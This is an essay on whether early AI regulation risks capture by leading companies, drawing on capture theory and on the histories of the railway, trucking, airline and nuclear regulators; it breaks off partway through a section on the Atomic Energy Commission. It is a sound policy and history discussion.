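# Regulatory capture as a risk of early AI regulation

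## The case for acting early and the fear of captured rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Economists and political scientists have written about it since the 1950s, often using railways, trucking, airlines and broadcasting as examples. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), it has become an argument against regulating quickly. Some researchers want governments to enact safeguards on advanced AI soon, such as compulsory safety tests or human oversight of critical decisions, because they expect the companies and other groups that gain power from AI to be able to block such laws later. Critics answer that rules written in a hurry, about a technology few legislators understand, are the easiest for leading AI companies to shape in their favor. Such rules could shield those companies from competitors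 for years without making anyone safer.

Both arguments start from a suspicion of corporate power. Advocates of early action expect companies to block good rules later, while their critics expect the same companies to get bad rules adopted now, and both could be right.

### Why the window might close

The closing-window argument holds that safeguards must come before their opponents grow too strong. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) supply most of its reasoning in *Gradual Disempowerment*, although their subject is wider than regulation. They argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by machines. In their account, these three systems serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labor. Pay for labor has made up about 60 percent of US economic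 output for over a century. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably willing to cooperate. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to do so, much as states with large oil revenues can ignore their populations.

Applied to regulation, the argument runs as follows:

1. Companies that build AI already have a financial motive to resist some regulation, and the motive grows as their products become more valuable.
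2. Economic power buys influence over policy and public opinion, and favorable policy brings more economic power. The tobacco industry's decades-long campaign is an example.
3. As AI replaces human labor, the people who might insist on safeguards lose leverage. Strikes threaten less, consumers have less to spend, and the state needs its citizens less.
4. Opposition to safeguards therefore strengthens while support for them weakens, until governments can no longer enact them.
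5. So governments must enact safeguards before then.

The first three steps come from Kulveit and colleagues. The last two are a short inference from their warning that disempowerment could disable the ordinary means of correcting course and their view that intervention is still possible.

There is plenty of historical evidence for the second step. The third is a forecast, and it depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace most human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share, sometimes without stating it. The conclusion also doesn't follow directly from the fourth step, because a law that passes early must still survive later, when its opponents are stronger. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more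 value a limit sacrifices, the more firms gain by getting around it, and because countries that decline to adopt it may pull ahead economically.

Some evidence for acting early comes from the history of older technologies and so does not depend on forecasts. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, traced how US agencies missed their chance to regulate fracking and e-cigarettes. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule, answer comments on it, weigh its costs against its benefits and defend it in court. With a new technology, the agency lacks the facts to do this well, so it waits. Meanwhile, start-ups without lobbyists grow into an industry with a trade association and a workforce, and the public gets used to the product. By the time the evidence could justify a strict rule, the industry can defeat it. Wansley concedes that only examples can support the general claim, and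 offers these two, plus weaker evidence on self-driving cars.

AI only partly fits this pattern. Wansley's window exists because young firms have few political connections, but Google, Microsoft and Meta had large lobbying operations well before they released chatbots. The window may therefore have partly closed before the debate over AI safeguards began.

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma that now carries his name. Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, people and firms have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma does not settle when to act. People who press for early AI law accept the risk of regulating in ignorance to avoid the risk of regulating too late. To avoid both risks, Wansley proposes temporary moratoria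 during which agencies run experiments on the new technology, but he doubts that randomized experiments would be feasible or ethical for catastrophic risks, which worry many advocates of AI safeguards most.

### What counts as capture

The economic theory of capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, although his 1971 article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture" (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) attacked the belief that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices.

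Stigler put the most weight on control over entry, and his example of oil import quotas shows why. The quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well. Stigler explained that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, while quotas kept the gains among the firms already there. He proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Businesses today call a lasting barrier against competitors a moat.

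According to the same article, the quotas the government handed out in 1959 gave the smallest refineries 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. Small firms had more political influence than their market share would suggest. An industry can therefore capture a rule without its biggest members getting most of the benefit, so a claim that AI rules favor the leading developers needs evidence.

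Later economists studied how influence works. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed models in which officials move between agencies and industry, firms lobby by supplying information, and interest groups apply coercive pressure. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* follows Dal Bó in defining capture as regulated firms influencing and manipulating the authorities meant to supervise them. This definition fits AI less well than it fits a mature industry with an established regulator, because much of the struggle over AI is about what legislatures will enact.

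Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offer a definition that covers both statutes and agencies, and it is the one used at the start of this section. They attach a demanding test to it. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

- set out an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
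- show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high bar will miss some real cases of capture, but they think it is far more common to diagnose capture where there is none. In the closing chapter of the same volume, Moss and Carpenter write that compelling evidence no longer supports the older, more extreme diagnoses.

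They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace it entirely. This distinction matters to the dispute over timing because evidence that companies had shaped an early AI law in their favor would not by itself show that the law was worse than having none.

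Stigler had in mind entry-protecting capture, which produces rules that keep competitors out. Capture can also weaken regulation by removing, diluting or delaying rules, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture. Their examples include two US banking regulators that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, overrode state mortgage laws for the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss suspect that firms can more easily shape officials' thinking in favor of weaker rules than in favor of barriers to entry, because lighter rules can benefit every firm while a barrier helps some and hurts others.

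Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes a way of weakening regulation in AI that begins outside the legislature. Companies present techniques such as encryption and synthetic data (artificial records that stand in for real ones) as protections for the public, but Yew and Judge argue that the same techniques can put a company's data operations beyond the reach of existing law. Carpenter and Moss would still want evidence that a given company adopted the techniques for that purpose.

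Knowing who supports a rule does not settle whether it reflects capture. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a US workplace standard on cotton dust once they complied with it. He presumed that the cost of compliance now protected them from newcomers. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also persist through inertia, because any US law is hard to change, or because the public likes it. They also quote the economist Roger Noll's more basic objection that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will always find some.

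An AI company that endorses a testing law may hope to burden smaller rivals. It may also run the tests already, prefer a single national rule to many state ones, or believe the danger is real. It may also fear a careless competitor, since, as Wansley notes, the least cautious firm can turn the public against the whole industry. Leading AI companies may have had any of these motives for the licenses and standards they proposed in 2026. A company's support for a rule is a reason to examine what it asked for, what legislators changed in response, and whether the change harmed the public.

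### Three claims inside the objection

People who warn that early AI rules will be captured usually have three worries. The first is that the rules will protect large developers from smaller competitors, who can't spread the cost of lawyers, audits and paperwork over nearly as much revenue. The second is that established firms will write the rules, since they employ many of the people who understand the technology. The third is that the rules will lock in an immature design. For instance, a legislature might require a particular safety test, or treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for danger, and leave that choice in force after specialists have found something better.

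| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Early rules become moats | Entry or investment by smaller developers falls after a rule takes effect, more than in comparable places without the rule | Small firms are exempt in practice, or they keep entering and gaining ground |
| Incumbents write the rules | Successive drafts move toward text the companies requested, at a cost to the public | Companies opposed the main duties and lost, or their suggestions made the rule work better |
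| Early rules freeze immature designs | Firms must keep using a method that specialists have abandoned | Regulators update the technical details without a new political fight |

One of these claims can be true without the others. Incumbents might write a rule so weak that it burdens nobody, which would be capture without a moat. Legislators might ignore the companies and still pass a law that only the richest can afford to obey. That would harm competition, but Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, because the industry did not bring it about. Freezing does not require industry influence either. Honest drafters who know too little can cause it on their own, which is Collingridge's early difficulty applied to law.

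Public fear can also make rules permanent. Wansley worries that one vivid but unrepresentative accident could lead the public to support permanent restrictions on a technology whose benefits exceed its risks. Wansley proposes a temporary limit before any accident happens, so this argument against haste also supports acting early.

### Who makes the objection, and what they fear

Free-market critics continue Stigler's line of argument. Calabria, an economist associated with the libertarian Cato Institute, holds that the best way to prevent capture is often not to regulate at all, and cites entry restrictions on hairdressers and florists. Where regulation is needed, Calabria wants transparent procedures with checks and balances. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies the older "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales out of conviction, and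 bootleggers quietly profited from the bans. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, sincere people whose rules may enrich someone else. The theory explains how such a coalition could form, but it does not establish that any particular AI company is a bootlegger.

Developers of open models have a narrower fear, that a law will make them responsible for every later use of their models. They publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and alter the model. They cannot then recall the copies or watch how people use them. Such a law could end open publication while leaving companies that sell access through their own servers largely unaffected, even if the law was well meant and nobody had lobbied for it.

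Critics of corporate power approach capture differently. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, accepts that researchers, politicians and the public support safety rules for AI, but argues that the field has enormous potential for capture. Metcalf is concerned with powerful organizations that use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, and the paper examines the resulting harms and several proposals for reducing them. This standard is partly moral because applying it requires a view about which gains are unjust, whereas Carpenter and Moss's standard requires a view about what serves the public.

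Others in this camp worry mainly about weak or missing rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Ireland, lists 27 patterns of corporate influence and identifies 249 cases of them in 100 articles about the EU's AI law and three international AI summits. The count shows how widely writers report such influence, but a case that fits a pattern may not pass Carpenter and Moss's test, which also requires that policy changed and that the companies caused the change. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest, proposing an openly anti-capitalist AI policy with democratic control over the technology's infrastructure.

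People who use the word "capture" may disagree about what went wrong. Suppose a legislature considers a bill requiring licenses and outside audits but, after months of industry lobbying, passes a law that only requires companies to publish a safety policy. A free-market critic might be relieved that a barrier to entry was removed, while a critic of corporate power would see companies getting the weaker law they lobbied for.

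## How economic regulators came to protect the firms they regulated: railways, trucking and airlines

The fear that early AI rules will shield established firms from competition draws heavily on the history of American transport. For decades two federal agencies, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) and the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), controlled much of the freight and passenger business between US states, including which firms could enter it and what they could charge. Congress told both agencies to serve the public, but by the 1970s many economists thought they were running cartels, groups of firms that keep prices up by agreeing not to compete. Historians still disagree about how this happened and what the railways originally wanted from regulation.

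### How a law can hold a cartel together

Cartels tend to collapse when left alone. Suppose ten trucking firms serve a route, a load costs $60 to carry, and the firms agree to charge $100. Each carries ten loads a week and earns $400. A firm that quietly offers $95 and doubles its traffic earns $700. Every member has the same incentive to undercut, and once a few do, the price falls back toward $60. Even if all ten keep to the agreement, an outsider drawn by the $40 margin can buy a truck and take some of the traffic. The members also cannot sue a firm that breaks the agreement, because the Sherman Act of 1890 outlawed price-fixing agreements, and the Supreme Court applied it to railways in 1897.

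Price regulation can stop members of a cartel from undercutting each other. If carriers must publish their rates and charge exactly those rates, secret discounts become illegal. If the agency can also set minimum rates, or suspend a price cut when rivals complain, it can block open discounts too. An agency that can set only maximum rates protects customers and gives a cartel little help.

Control over entry limits competition from new carriers. A new carrier typically needs a certificate, and to get one it must show that the public needs the extra service. Existing carriers can argue at the hearing that the public does not need it. Price control alone would not protect them, because newcomers could charge the approved $100 and the same traffic would spread over more trucks until nobody made much money.

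Immunity from antitrust law lets competing firms agree on rates. Railways and trucking firms had far more rates, for different combinations of goods and towns, than an agency could work out for itself. Immunity meant that competitors could meet in a "rate bureau", settle a rate together and file it for approval. Otherwise, each firm would have had to choose its own rates, and prosecutors could have treated a joint proposal as a conspiracy.

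Even with a regulator's help, a cartel can lose its extra profits. Customers may switch to a substitute, so an agency that protects railways will eventually want power over trucks and barges. Firms that cannot compete on price may also spend those profits on better service, as the airlines did.

| | Railways, 1887 | Railways, after 1920 | Trucking, after 1935 | Airlines, after 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
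| Entry | No federal control | ICC approval for new lines | ICC certificate or permit | CAB certificate naming the routes |
| Prices | Published rates, no legal minimum | ICC could set minimum rates | ICC could set minimum rates | CAB could set or limit fares |
| Joint action | Sharing of traffic or revenue banned | Sharing allowed with ICC approval; rate bureaus immune from 1948 | Rate bureaus immune from 1948 | Agreements lawful with CAB approval |

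### Did the railways want the Act of 1887?

Many American towns in the 1880s had a single railway, which could charge almost whatever it liked, while several lines competed for traffic between big cities. Farmers and merchants demanded regulation, and some states introduced it. In October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about the Wabash railway, that states could not regulate interstate traffic. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act a few months later. The Act required "reasonable and just" rates, made railways publish them, and restricted charging more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line. It also banned pooling, in which competitors divided traffic or revenue among themselves.

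The historian Gabriel Kolko reversed the usual account of this law. In *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1965), he argued that railways welcomed federal regulation because their private agreements kept failing and they could not stabilize rates and profits by themselves. He called them "the most important single advocates of federal regulation from 1877 to 1916". He thought they also preferred federal regulation to state laws, which they found more punitive and harder to influence. In a critical article also titled *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, Harbeson (1967) points out that Kolko accepted that the railways had not deliberately started the movement for regulation, and that no law could have passed without support from shippers, the customers who sent goods by rail.

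The ban on pooling fits poorly with Kolko's account. *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history from the Mises Institute that is sympathetic to Kolko's view, reports the 1879 Senate testimony of Albert Fink, who organized the eastern railways' pool. He said he approved of published rates and a ban on secret rebates, but wanted a federal commission to enforce pools. In 1887 Congress required published rates but outlawed pools, and it gave the railways no control over entry and no minimum rates.

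Economists have tried to settle the question with share prices. If investors expected the Act to raise profits, railway shares should have risen as its passage became more likely. In *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, Prager (1989) found that they rose significantly, and that they fell in the 1890s when courts cut back the commission's powers. Prager took this as support for the view that railways welcomed regulation as a way to enforce cartel-like agreements.

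Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, also found gains for the railways but attributed them to the rule about short trips rather than to a cartel. Suppose a railway charges $10 a ton between Chicago and New York, where it has rivals, and $15 a ton from a small town along the way, where it has none. Strictly applied, the rule forbids this, so the railway must cut the $15, raise the $10, or do some of each. If it alone raised the $10, it would lose traffic to competitors. But those competitors also serve towns where they have no rivals, and they are bound by the same rule. All of them therefore carry less freight between the big cities, and the price there rises without an agreement between them.

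In their model, the short-haul price is higher than the long-haul price before the Act, and the rule forces the two to be equal. Each railway loses because it can no longer charge its most profitable local price, but gains because its rivals also cut their long-haul volume. The gain is more likely to exceed the loss when long-haul customers respond strongly to price and local customers do not. The gain disappears if competition is so fierce that no railway expects its own volume to affect the long-haul price. Local prices then have to fall all the way to the long-haul price, and the railways lose.

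To test this, Gilligan and colleagues followed monthly returns from 1884 to 1888 on five groups of railway securities and on shares in coal companies, which were major short-haul shippers. After allowing for movements in the wider market and economy, they found that coal shares gained 15.8 percent more than expected around the Wabash ruling and the commission's first steps in the spring of 1887. The railway groups gained between 2.3 and 13.1 percent more than expected. Among the railways, the southern lines gained most, although they reportedly had the most successful cartel of the period. If the Act had worked by propping up cartels, the largest gains should have gone to the railways whose private cartels kept breaking down.

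The three economists later retreated from part of this explanation. The commission's early interpretations of the short-haul rule had reversed some of the railways' gains, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rule had produced them. They kept the broader conclusion that the law served several interests. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989), in *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice*, trace this to Congress, where short-haul shippers had more influence in the House, railways had more in the Senate, and a bill had to pass both.

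All of these share-price results deserve caution. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, examined twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that such tests were surprisingly poor at detecting any effect, because investors generally saw the announcements coming. The Wabash ruling made a federal law more likely, but it also struck down state laws that many railways disliked, so part of the rise in share prices that autumn may have been relief that those laws were gone. Poole and Rosenthal had a similar problem, because the ruling came between the two House votes they wanted to compare and changed both the bill and what would happen if no bill passed.

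The commission's conduct after it gained real power over rates is better evidence. The Hepburn Act of 1906 allowed it to set maximum rates, and from 1911 the railways repeatedly asked for general increases. Huntington's *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) recounts that the commission refused these requests or granted a small fraction of the increases, and held out through 1917 while other prices soared. Some writers think this did the industry lasting damage. The Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads* summarizes Phillip Longman's argument that the average price of moving a ton of freight one mile fell by nearly 24 percent in the years after 1897, even as costs rose. Railways borrowed to expand, and by the middle of the 1910s many were in desperate financial condition. Reason's *Back on Track* (1992) draws on the historian Albro Martin, whose *Enterprise Denied* also traces the railways'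 decline to the years between 1897 and 1917.

Kolko's account of what railway managers wanted has also been criticized. *Railroad Management and the Interplay of Federal and State Regulation, 1885–1916* (1976), a study of two leading rail journals, questions whether managers wanted to replace a patchwork of state controls with uniform national rules. The historian Maury Klein, quoted on the free-market blog MasterResource, judged Kolko's version of capture "pretty thoroughly demolished". That may be too strong, since Fink at least wanted a federal commission. But the commission refused the railways higher rates during steep inflation, which an agency working for them would hardly have done.

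### The commission after 1920

Huntington, then a young political scientist at Harvard, argued that the commission turned to the railways because it needed allies. An agency needs political support to defend its budget and powers. Until the First World War, the ICC got it from farmers, shippers and reforming presidents. Then the worst abuses ended and shippers lost interest. Farmers lost influence as people moved to cities, and Presidents Harding and Coolidge were reluctant to restrict business. The railways, meanwhile, had decided that they could accept regulation, and the commission sought their support instead.

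The railways' support was valuable to the ICC. In 1950 President Truman proposed nearly identical reorganizations of several commissions that would concentrate administrative authority in a chairman chosen by the president. Railway witnesses and their associates dominated the Senate hearings. The Senate rejected the ICC plan by 66 votes to 13, but five days later it allowed the plans for the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission to take effect.

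Huntington measured what the railways got in return by comparing freight rates with wholesale prices, setting both at 100 in 1913. From 1924 to 1929, rates were at about 165 and prices at about 140. By 1932, wholesale prices had dropped more than 30 percent from their 1929 level, yet the commission had let freight rates rise slightly. In 1945, rates were at 173.8 and prices at 151.6. Postwar inflation had nearly closed the gap by 1950.

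This comparison probably overstates the favor. Wholesale prices are a poor guide to the cost of running a railway, and if Longman is right, the commission was already holding rates too low in 1913. Congress also changed the commission's duties. The Transportation Act of 1920 required it to set rates that would give the industry as a whole a fair return on its investment. The Act also gave it power over minimum rates and new lines, and let it approve pools. Some of the commission's apparent shift toward the railways was therefore compliance with a new law.

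Trucking provides stronger evidence. By the early 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railways, and in 1932 the commission reported "substantially no demand" for regulation to protect shippers from high trucking charges. The demand for regulation came mainly from railways, which wanted minimum rates. The commission endorsed regulation anyway. Railway representatives helped to draft the bills, while the main farm organizations, most industrial shippers and, at first, most truckers opposed them. The truckers' association began to support regulation after the commission promised that a separate bureau would enforce the law, and Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act in 1935. The commission later took away many of that bureau's functions.

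The Act let existing truckers continue under a "grandfather clause", but the commission read the clause narrowly. It denied authorization to many truckers who had already been operating, and often limited the rest to certain goods, customers or territories. It also put them at a disadvantage on price. Between 1937 and 1940 trucking firms, unlike railways, had to justify cutting a competitive rate. Truckers had to set rates that covered all their costs, including a share of overheads, whereas railways could charge as little as the extra cost of carrying the load. In 1940 the commission let southern railways reduce charges on some 3,500 commodities without suspending the cuts for investigation, despite vigorous protests from truckers.

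This episode comes closer than the Act of 1887 to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The industry lobbied for a specific change and got it, and the customers whom regulation might have protected mostly opposed it. The public argument on the other side was that price wars during the Depression could ruin carriers and leave some shippers without reliable service. That argument does not explain why the commission applied looser standards to railways than to their competitors.

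Antitrust immunity came last. In 1932 the big western railways signed an agreement that set up elaborate procedures for settling disputes about rates. Members of the ICC knew of it for the eleven years it was in force, but the commission neither examined the details nor made the railways file it. The Justice Department learned of the agreement in 1943 and asked for a copy on April 9. The railways provided one on April 14 and filed another with the ICC the same day. They canceled the agreement on April 23, and the department then sued.

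The ICC and the railways asked Congress for protection from such suits, and in 1948 Congress passed the Reed-Bulwinkle Act over President Truman's veto. The act allowed the commission to approve agreements under which competing carriers set rates together, and exempted approved agreements from antitrust law. Each carrier kept a formal right to propose its own rate, but its competitors could protest, and the commission could suspend the new rate while it investigated.

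Who benefited from the regulation changed over time. When Huntington wrote, truckers were among the commission's fiercest critics and wanted Congress to break it up. By the 1970s, established trucking firms were defending the same system against deregulation because their certificates now kept out newcomers.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Airlines asked for regulation while their industry was still young. In the 1930s they were growing fast but losing money, several crashes had frightened the public, and there was little air traffic control beyond what the biggest airlines provided. Federal regulation was one of the first things their new trade association campaigned for. Congress responded with the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, and a reorganization in 1940 gave the Act's powers of economic regulation to the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB).

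The board had more of the powers a cartel needs than the ICC had in 1887. Airlines needed a certificate or an exemption to carry passengers between states, and each certificate named the cities on the route. The board could permit a flight from A to B to C but forbid a nonstop flight from A to C. It decided fares, and in practice airlines on the same route charged the same. Airlines also needed its approval to merge, abandon a market or make agreements with each other, and that approval sometimes shielded them from antitrust law.

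Between 1939 and 1941 the authorities certified 19 domestic airlines that had been flying before the Act. Sixteen of these survived the war as the "trunk" airlines, which flew the main routes. The board never added another before deregulation in 1978, and mergers reduced the group to about ten. It let operators of very small aircraft fly where they pleased, and from 1943 onward it licensed airlines to serve small cities, but neither group threatened the trunks on their main routes. When a trunk airline struggled, the board tended to award it better routes or let it merge with a stronger one, so trunk airlines almost never failed.

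Competitors entered the market through a pre-war exemption for unscheduled flights. It was meant for small charter operators, but it let anyone with a plane start operating without a certificate. Surplus military aircraft and trained pilots were plentiful after 1945, and the board had registered 162 of these "irregular" carriers with larger planes by August 1948, when it stopped registering them. They put more seats in each plane and cut amenities. A one-way trip between Los Angeles and New York cost as little as $88, compared with $143 on a scheduled airline. People generally credit these carriers with inventing coach class, which the board then had to press the scheduled airlines to offer.

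The board alternated between restricting the irregulars and giving them more freedom. In 1949 it withdrew the blanket exemption and made each carrier apply for its own. Two years later a Senate committee accused it of oppressing the irregulars while it subsidized expensive flights for the well-off. In 1955 the board offered the surviving irregulars up to ten scheduled flights a month on any route, but the scheduled airlines sued, and the courts eventually found that the arrangement went beyond the board's powers. In 1957, after a fight that reached the Supreme Court, the board shut down the most successful group, North American Airlines, which had combined the flights of five irregular carriers into a regular service.

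Congress settled the dispute in 1962 with a law that limited the irregulars to charter flights after a two-year transition. The fatal crash of a financially weak carrier's plane the previous November had strengthened the case for restriction. Some of the law's supporters surely cared about safety, but the law also removed the scheduled airlines' cheapest competitors, which had earned only about 5 percent of the industry's revenue in 1953.

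Some of the board's policies benefited smaller communities rather than the airlines. Fares tended to be too low on short routes and too high on long ones, so passengers on long flights helped pay for service to smaller places that might otherwise have lost it. Defenders of the system could fairly call this a public purpose, although direct subsidies would have achieved it without closing the main routes to new airlines.

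### Fares inside California and Texas

The board had no authority over an airline that flew within one state and kept out of interstate commerce. California was big enough to support such airlines, and they gave economists a comparison group, which is rare in this subject.

Michael Levine's *Is Regulation Necessary?* (1965) compared fares on two routes. Pacific Southwest Airlines and its competitors flew the 340 or so miles between Los Angeles and San Francisco for as little as $11.43, or about 3.4 cents a mile. Between Boston and Washington, about 400 miles apart, the lowest fare on airlines regulated by the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) was $24.65, or about 6.2 cents a mile. Some CAB-regulated airlines also flew the California route and cut their fares there to compete, so differences between the companies cannot explain the whole gap.

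William Jordan (1970), in *Airline Regulation in America*, studied the Californian carriers and estimated that fares elsewhere would have been 32 to 47 percent lower without the board's regulation. Theodore Keeler (1972), in *Airline Regulation and Market Performance*, calculated competitive fares from the cost of flying a route efficiently instead of using fares on a similar unregulated route. By his estimates, regulated fares in 1968 were 20 to 95 percent above the competitive level, with the biggest excess on long routes.

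A second case came from Texas, where Southwest Airlines began flying in 1971. By the middle of the decade it charged $23.15 before tax on weekdays, and $13.89 in the evenings and at weekends, for the 239 miles between Dallas and Houston. The CAB's fare between Las Vegas and Los Angeles, almost exactly the same distance, was $28.70. Southwest was therefore about a fifth cheaper at peak times and about half the price off-peak.

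None of these routes was a perfect match for the federally regulated ones. Los Angeles to San Francisco was among the busiest air routes in the world, and the weather was mostly good. The intrastate airlines flew fuller planes, served few small towns, and did not have to transfer bags and passengers to other companies. States also regulated these airlines. California's utilities commission supervised fares throughout the period and gained control over entry in 1965, and Southwest needed a Texas certificate, which the existing airlines fought in court for years. The studies therefore compare strict federal control with milder state control. Differences in traffic and service probably explain part of the gap in fares, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

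High fares did not make the airlines very rich. The law barred the board from limiting flights, so airlines that could not compete on price added departures and improved service, which left more seats empty. Passengers therefore lost more than shareholders gained. The fare comparisons estimate what the board's policy cost passengers, but they do not prove capture, since a well-meaning board could have set fares too high by mistake. The evidence of capture is in how the policy arose and whom it kept out.

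### Captured at birth or later

*Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (Bernstein, 1955) gave the best-known account of gradual capture, describing an agency's life cycle in four stages. In gestation, public anger builds until a legislature creates an agency. In youth, the agency is eager but inexperienced, and it faces a well-organized industry. By maturity, the public has moved on, and the agency comes to see the industry's health as its own responsibility. In old age, it mainly defends existing arrangements. Huntington agreed about the drift but blamed the ICC's decline specifically on its loyalty to railways after trucks and planes had overtaken them.

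The railways fit this account fairly well, but trucking and the airlines do not. The 1935 trucking law favored the railways from the start, and the airlines lobbied for their own regulator and kept its protection for forty years. Even so, the airlines' protection depended partly on how the board interpreted its statute, which required it to certify airlines that the public needed. The board chose to read this as a reason to keep new trunk airlines out.

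Weingast (1978) offers a theory that can explain all three industries. In this theory, politicians look after a large, scattered group such as passengers or shippers as long as its members vote on the issue. When those voters stop, producers take over the agency's policy, and when they start again, a captured agency can recover. On this view, an agency's age matters less than whether anyone outside the industry is paying attention. The CAB's last years fit the theory, since it endorsed deregulation in 1976, the year after widely reported Senate hearings on its treatment of passengers.

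The airlines are the most troubling of these cases for anyone worried about early rules. Congress acted when the industry was barely a decade old, for reasons that included safety, and gave permanent rights to the companies already operating. The ICC's history suggests a different worry, that later amendments can give a reasonably balanced law the features of a cartel.

### What safety rules leave out

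Economists in the 1970s distinguished these agencies from newer ones that dealt with pollution, workplaces and consumer products. A 1977 review from the Cato Institute calls the older kind economic regulation, which usually covers an industry's rates and services, and the newer kind social regulation, which specifies what a product must be like or how firms must make it. Aviation had both kinds. The CAB decided whether an airline could fly a route and what it could charge, while the Federal Aviation Administration decided whether its planes and crews were safe. California's low-fare airlines were exempt from CAB regulation but met the same federal safety rules as other airlines, and they still charged about half as much as airlines on a comparable regulated route.

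A safety rule of this kind does not make a newcomer prove that the market needs it, stop anyone from cutting prices, or let competitors agree on prices. Firms that want a cartel would have to get those powers elsewhere. A safety rule can still burden small firms more than large ones, and American Heritage reports that critics on the left accused safety and environmental agencies, too, of surrendering to business.

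The same distinction applies to proposals for AI regulation. A law that makes every frontier developer test its models and publish the results controls neither entry nor price. A license to train such models is closer to an airline certificate, particularly if officials may refuse one for reasons other than safety or if existing companies receive theirs automatically. An antitrust exemption that let leading developers agree on common standards, perhaps through an industry standards body, would be narrower than Reed-Bulwinkle if it covered only safety. If it also let them agree on prices, or on who may release a model, it would give them powers much like those the railways spent decades seeking.

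## Safety regulators that promote or depend on their industry: nuclear power and aircraft

A safety agency can come to favor its industry even if it doesn't set prices or keep rivals out. The law may make it responsible for both the industry's growth and the public's safety, which gives it a reason to avoid strict rules that could slow growth. Or the agency may be unable to judge a design without help from the engineers who made it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which oversaw American nuclear power until 1975, is the standard example of conflicting duties. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once had a similar conflict, but it is now better known for relying on Boeing engineers to check the company's aircraft.

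### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies in 1954, largely because it feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from its hazards. The agency also continued to make nuclear weapons. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these duties were incompatible within one agency. Their criticism is more convincing because both wrote as official historians for the AEC's successor and give its safety staff considerable credit.

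The pressure for speed came more from Congress than from the industry. Utilities were wary of a technology that cost more than coal and offered no quick profits, but Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was impatient and kept threatening to make the AEC build plants itself if private firms held back. AEC officials worried that strict rules would scare off the few investors they had. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, said the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power at birth.

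A dispute the next year showed how this affected safety decisions. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported privately that it lacked the information to say the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. Another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the panel's doubts the following day.

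The AEC offered the panel's report to the Joint Committee only if the committee would keep it confidential, and refused to give it to Michigan's governor. In August 1956 the commissioners voted three to one to approve construction, but required the company to resolve the safety questions before it could get an operating license. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily have issued such a permit, but said that waiting might delay a very important program.

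Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the expert panel in law, making its reports on license applications public and requiring hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because they were part of a law it badly wanted, which would have the government insure reactor owners for $500 million beyond the $60 million that private insurers offered. The Joint Committee's staff had also considered splitting the agency but advised against it, mainly because they thought a body that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people.

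### The cooling tests and the hearings of 1972 and 1973

Utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers in the mid-1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent. Manufacturers were designing plants of 800 megawatts and more, though nobody had run one much larger than 200 megawatts.

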